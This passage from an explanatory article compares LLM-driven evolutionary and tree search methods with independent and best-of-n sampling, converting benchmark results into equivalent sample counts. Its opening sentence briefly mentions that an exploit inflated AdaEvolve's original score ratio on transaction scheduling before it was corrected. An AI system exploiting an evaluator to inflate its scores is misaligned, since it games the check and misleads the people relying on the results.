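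An exploit can badly distort a count produced by the same calculation. AdaEvolve's original ratio of 5.06 on transaction scheduling would convert to about 10¹¹¹ times the pool, whereas the corrected ratio of 1.02 converts to about 20 times the pool.

The larger multiples are very uncertain. Rounding in the published ratio alone means the transaction-scheduling multiple could be anywhere from about 230 to 1,000. For EvoX on the Heilbronn problem, the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.24 to 1.36, which gives multiples from 57,000 to 6 million.

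The gain from the last doubling is also fragile, because it compares the best score in the whole pool with the average best score in a random half. A random half contains the top program only half the time, so the gain depends mainly on how far that program is ahead of the next few. On Cloudcast, a single program that scored 7.5% above a large group tied for second would produce the whole 3.63% gain.

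The assumption of constant percentage gains matters even more. If each doubling instead added the same number of points to the score, the multiple for the Heilbronn problem would be about 1.7 million, while Cloudcast's would rise only to 2.7. If each doubling gained 10% less than the one before, Cloudcast would need 3.0 times the pool, but sampling on the Heilbronn problem would level off about 13% above its current score and never catch up with search. The Cloudcast estimate is fairly stable because it requires extrapolating by less than two doublings. The Heilbronn data support little more than the conclusion that the count is far larger than the pool.

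### How well do simpler methods do?

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems from an earlier paper on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompt, which gave few hints. One baseline was independent sampling. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, puts a random selection of those that ran successfully into the prompt, regardless of score, and then generates another batch.

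Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five, by margins ranging from less than 0.1% to about 7%. The sequential baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so another could easily change a few of these results.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, so ShinkaEvolve's result on those was equivalent to at most the number of samples $20 would buy. On the other five, its result was equivalent to more samples than that, but the scores alone don't show how many more.

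On circle packing, independent sampling reached 2.632 in the study by Gideoni and colleagues, only 0.15% below ShinkaEvolve's 2.636. Oved and colleagues found a gap of up to 4% on the same problem, with no sign that more samples would close it. The two studies used different prompts, and Gideoni and colleagues sampled from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than the gpt-5-mini used by Oved and colleagues. Oved and colleagues may therefore have found no finite equivalent sample count because of their model and prompt, rather than because of the problem itself.

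The sequential baseline did especially well on the Heilbronn problem. It scored 0.0365, matching AlphaEvolve and beating ShinkaEvolve (0.0356) and independent sampling (0.0334). Showing the model earlier programs seems to help on this problem, even without selecting the best ones. This fits Oved and colleagues' explanation that repeated editing is useful for this problem.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested three other kinds of task:

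- On ten problems from ALE-Bench, which asks for programs that find good solutions to hard optimization problems, each method generated 50 programs. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. An equal number of programs usually favors evolution, so its longer prompts can't explain this loss.
- In ten machine learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in only two. The sequential baseline did so in six, so seeing earlier programs appears to matter more here.
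- In a test of programs that combine several model calls to answer mathematics questions, independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve were practically indistinguishable. After more careful evaluation, a run of ShinkaEvolve's program had a 49% chance of beating a run of the one from independent sampling. The original scores came from only three evaluations per question, and both methods had partly selected for luck.

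In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), Jacob Beck, Philip Ogren and Ari Kobren argue for another simple method. Oved and colleagues describe it as repeatedly sampling edits to the best verified solution so far, without an archive. Beck and colleagues call it better than repeated sampling, evolution and training in their title, and they report a state-of-the-art circle packing. Like the "Sequential BoN" baseline, hill sampling is a sequential search despite its name. Oved and colleagues note that Beck and colleagues measure compute by elapsed time, so the two papers' results aren't directly comparable.

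### When running a candidate is the main expense

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) compared best-of-n with GPT-5's evolutionary search for better ways to train a small language model. *Continually self-improving AI* included the same comparison two months later. An automated system wrote the code for each idea and ran the experiment. The score was the reciprocal of the trained model's error on held-out text, so a lower error gave a higher score.

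The first batch of the search contained 80 new ideas, like the best-of-80 baseline. In the second batch, half the ideas were variations on earlier ones that had beaten the starting code. For the other half, GPT-5 received a random selection of earlier ideas and instructions to propose something completely different. The share of variations then rose from batch to batch.

Each experiment trained a model for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, so testing 240 ideas took about 800 GPU-hours. The extra tokens in the search's prompts probably required very little compute in comparison. Counting candidates is therefore reasonable here, although it was misleading in the study by Oved and colleagues.

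The paper shows the search's lead over best-of-n only in a graph. After three batches, the search was equivalent to more than 240 independent samples. Finding the exact number would require extending the best-of-n curve until it reached the search's score. The comparison covers only one model, one task and the first three of the search's ten batches.

Si and colleagues ran the full search with two other models. The search with Claude 4.5 Opus kept producing better ideas throughout the ten batches, while those with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet tended to level off early. Once a search levels off, its equivalent sample count stays the same while its budget keeps growing, so its exchange rate falls.

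Sonnet's best result shows how a search can build on a discovery. The task was to improve a method for training a model to solve mathematics problems, and the original code reached 48.0% accuracy. The best of 50 independent ideas from Sonnet reached 60.4%. In the search, Sonnet found that a simpler training objective worked better, kept it, and tuned the other settings around it, reaching 69.4% within the first 150 ideas. The search had tried three times as many ideas, so the nine-point difference is not all due to feedback.

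Feedback did not help in every form. Si and colleagues also used the experiments' scores to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to suggest better ideas. On the mathematics task, 40 rounds of training raised average accuracy from 25.3% to 34.3% but did not improve the best idea in each round. On the other task, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 suggestions at the start and 119 by the end. Best-of-n from the trained model would therefore gain little, because it depends on the best ideas, not the average.

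### Tree search with an unreliable guide

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several tree searches with best-of-8 on 23 mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions, and a process reward model of the same size graded the steps. Best-of-8 used the grade for the last step to choose among complete solutions.

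| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated | Samples the same tokens would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million | 8 |
| Beam search | 71.8–71.9% | 202–210 million | about 20 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million | about 87 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0–48.1% | 652–680 million | about 65 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but beam search used about 2.5 times as many tokens and Monte Carlo tree search about 11 times as many. If each method was equivalent to eight samples, their exchange rates in tokens would be about 0.4 and 0.09, respectively. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-graded partial solution anywhere in the tree, often failed to finish a solution.

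The reward model's grades help explain these results. The correlation between the grade and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A tree search uses early grades to decide which solutions to continue, whereas best-of-8 can choose among finished solutions using their last grades.

More draws per step did not help either. A search that kept the highest-graded option at each step was 71.6% accurate with six options per step and 71.2% accurate with twenty. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a method that keeps drawing options until the expected improvement in the grade is too small to justify another draw, and it did significantly worse than best-of-8. Redrawing each step until it passed a check worked well in the earlier 20-step example, but with a less reliable check, redrawing can settle on a step that the reward model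 overrates.

These counts are based on accuracy, the measure the paper uses to compare the methods. The searches might have higher counts if they were based on the reward model's grades instead. Errors in those grades also lowered the accuracy of best-of-8. At least one of the eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, but the sample with the best grade was correct about seven percentage points less often.

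Most of the benchmarks are also unlikely to produce a large equivalent count, because independent samples are already correct so often. The hardest benchmarks were the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Monte Carlo tree search solved 15 of their 60 problems, compared with 9 for best-of-8, and at least one of the eight samples was correct on only 13. This agrees with the finding by Yu and colleagues that sequential methods help most on hard problems. But the difference of six problems could be partly luck, and 87 independent samples, which would have used as many tokens as the tree search, might have included a correct answer to just as many problems.
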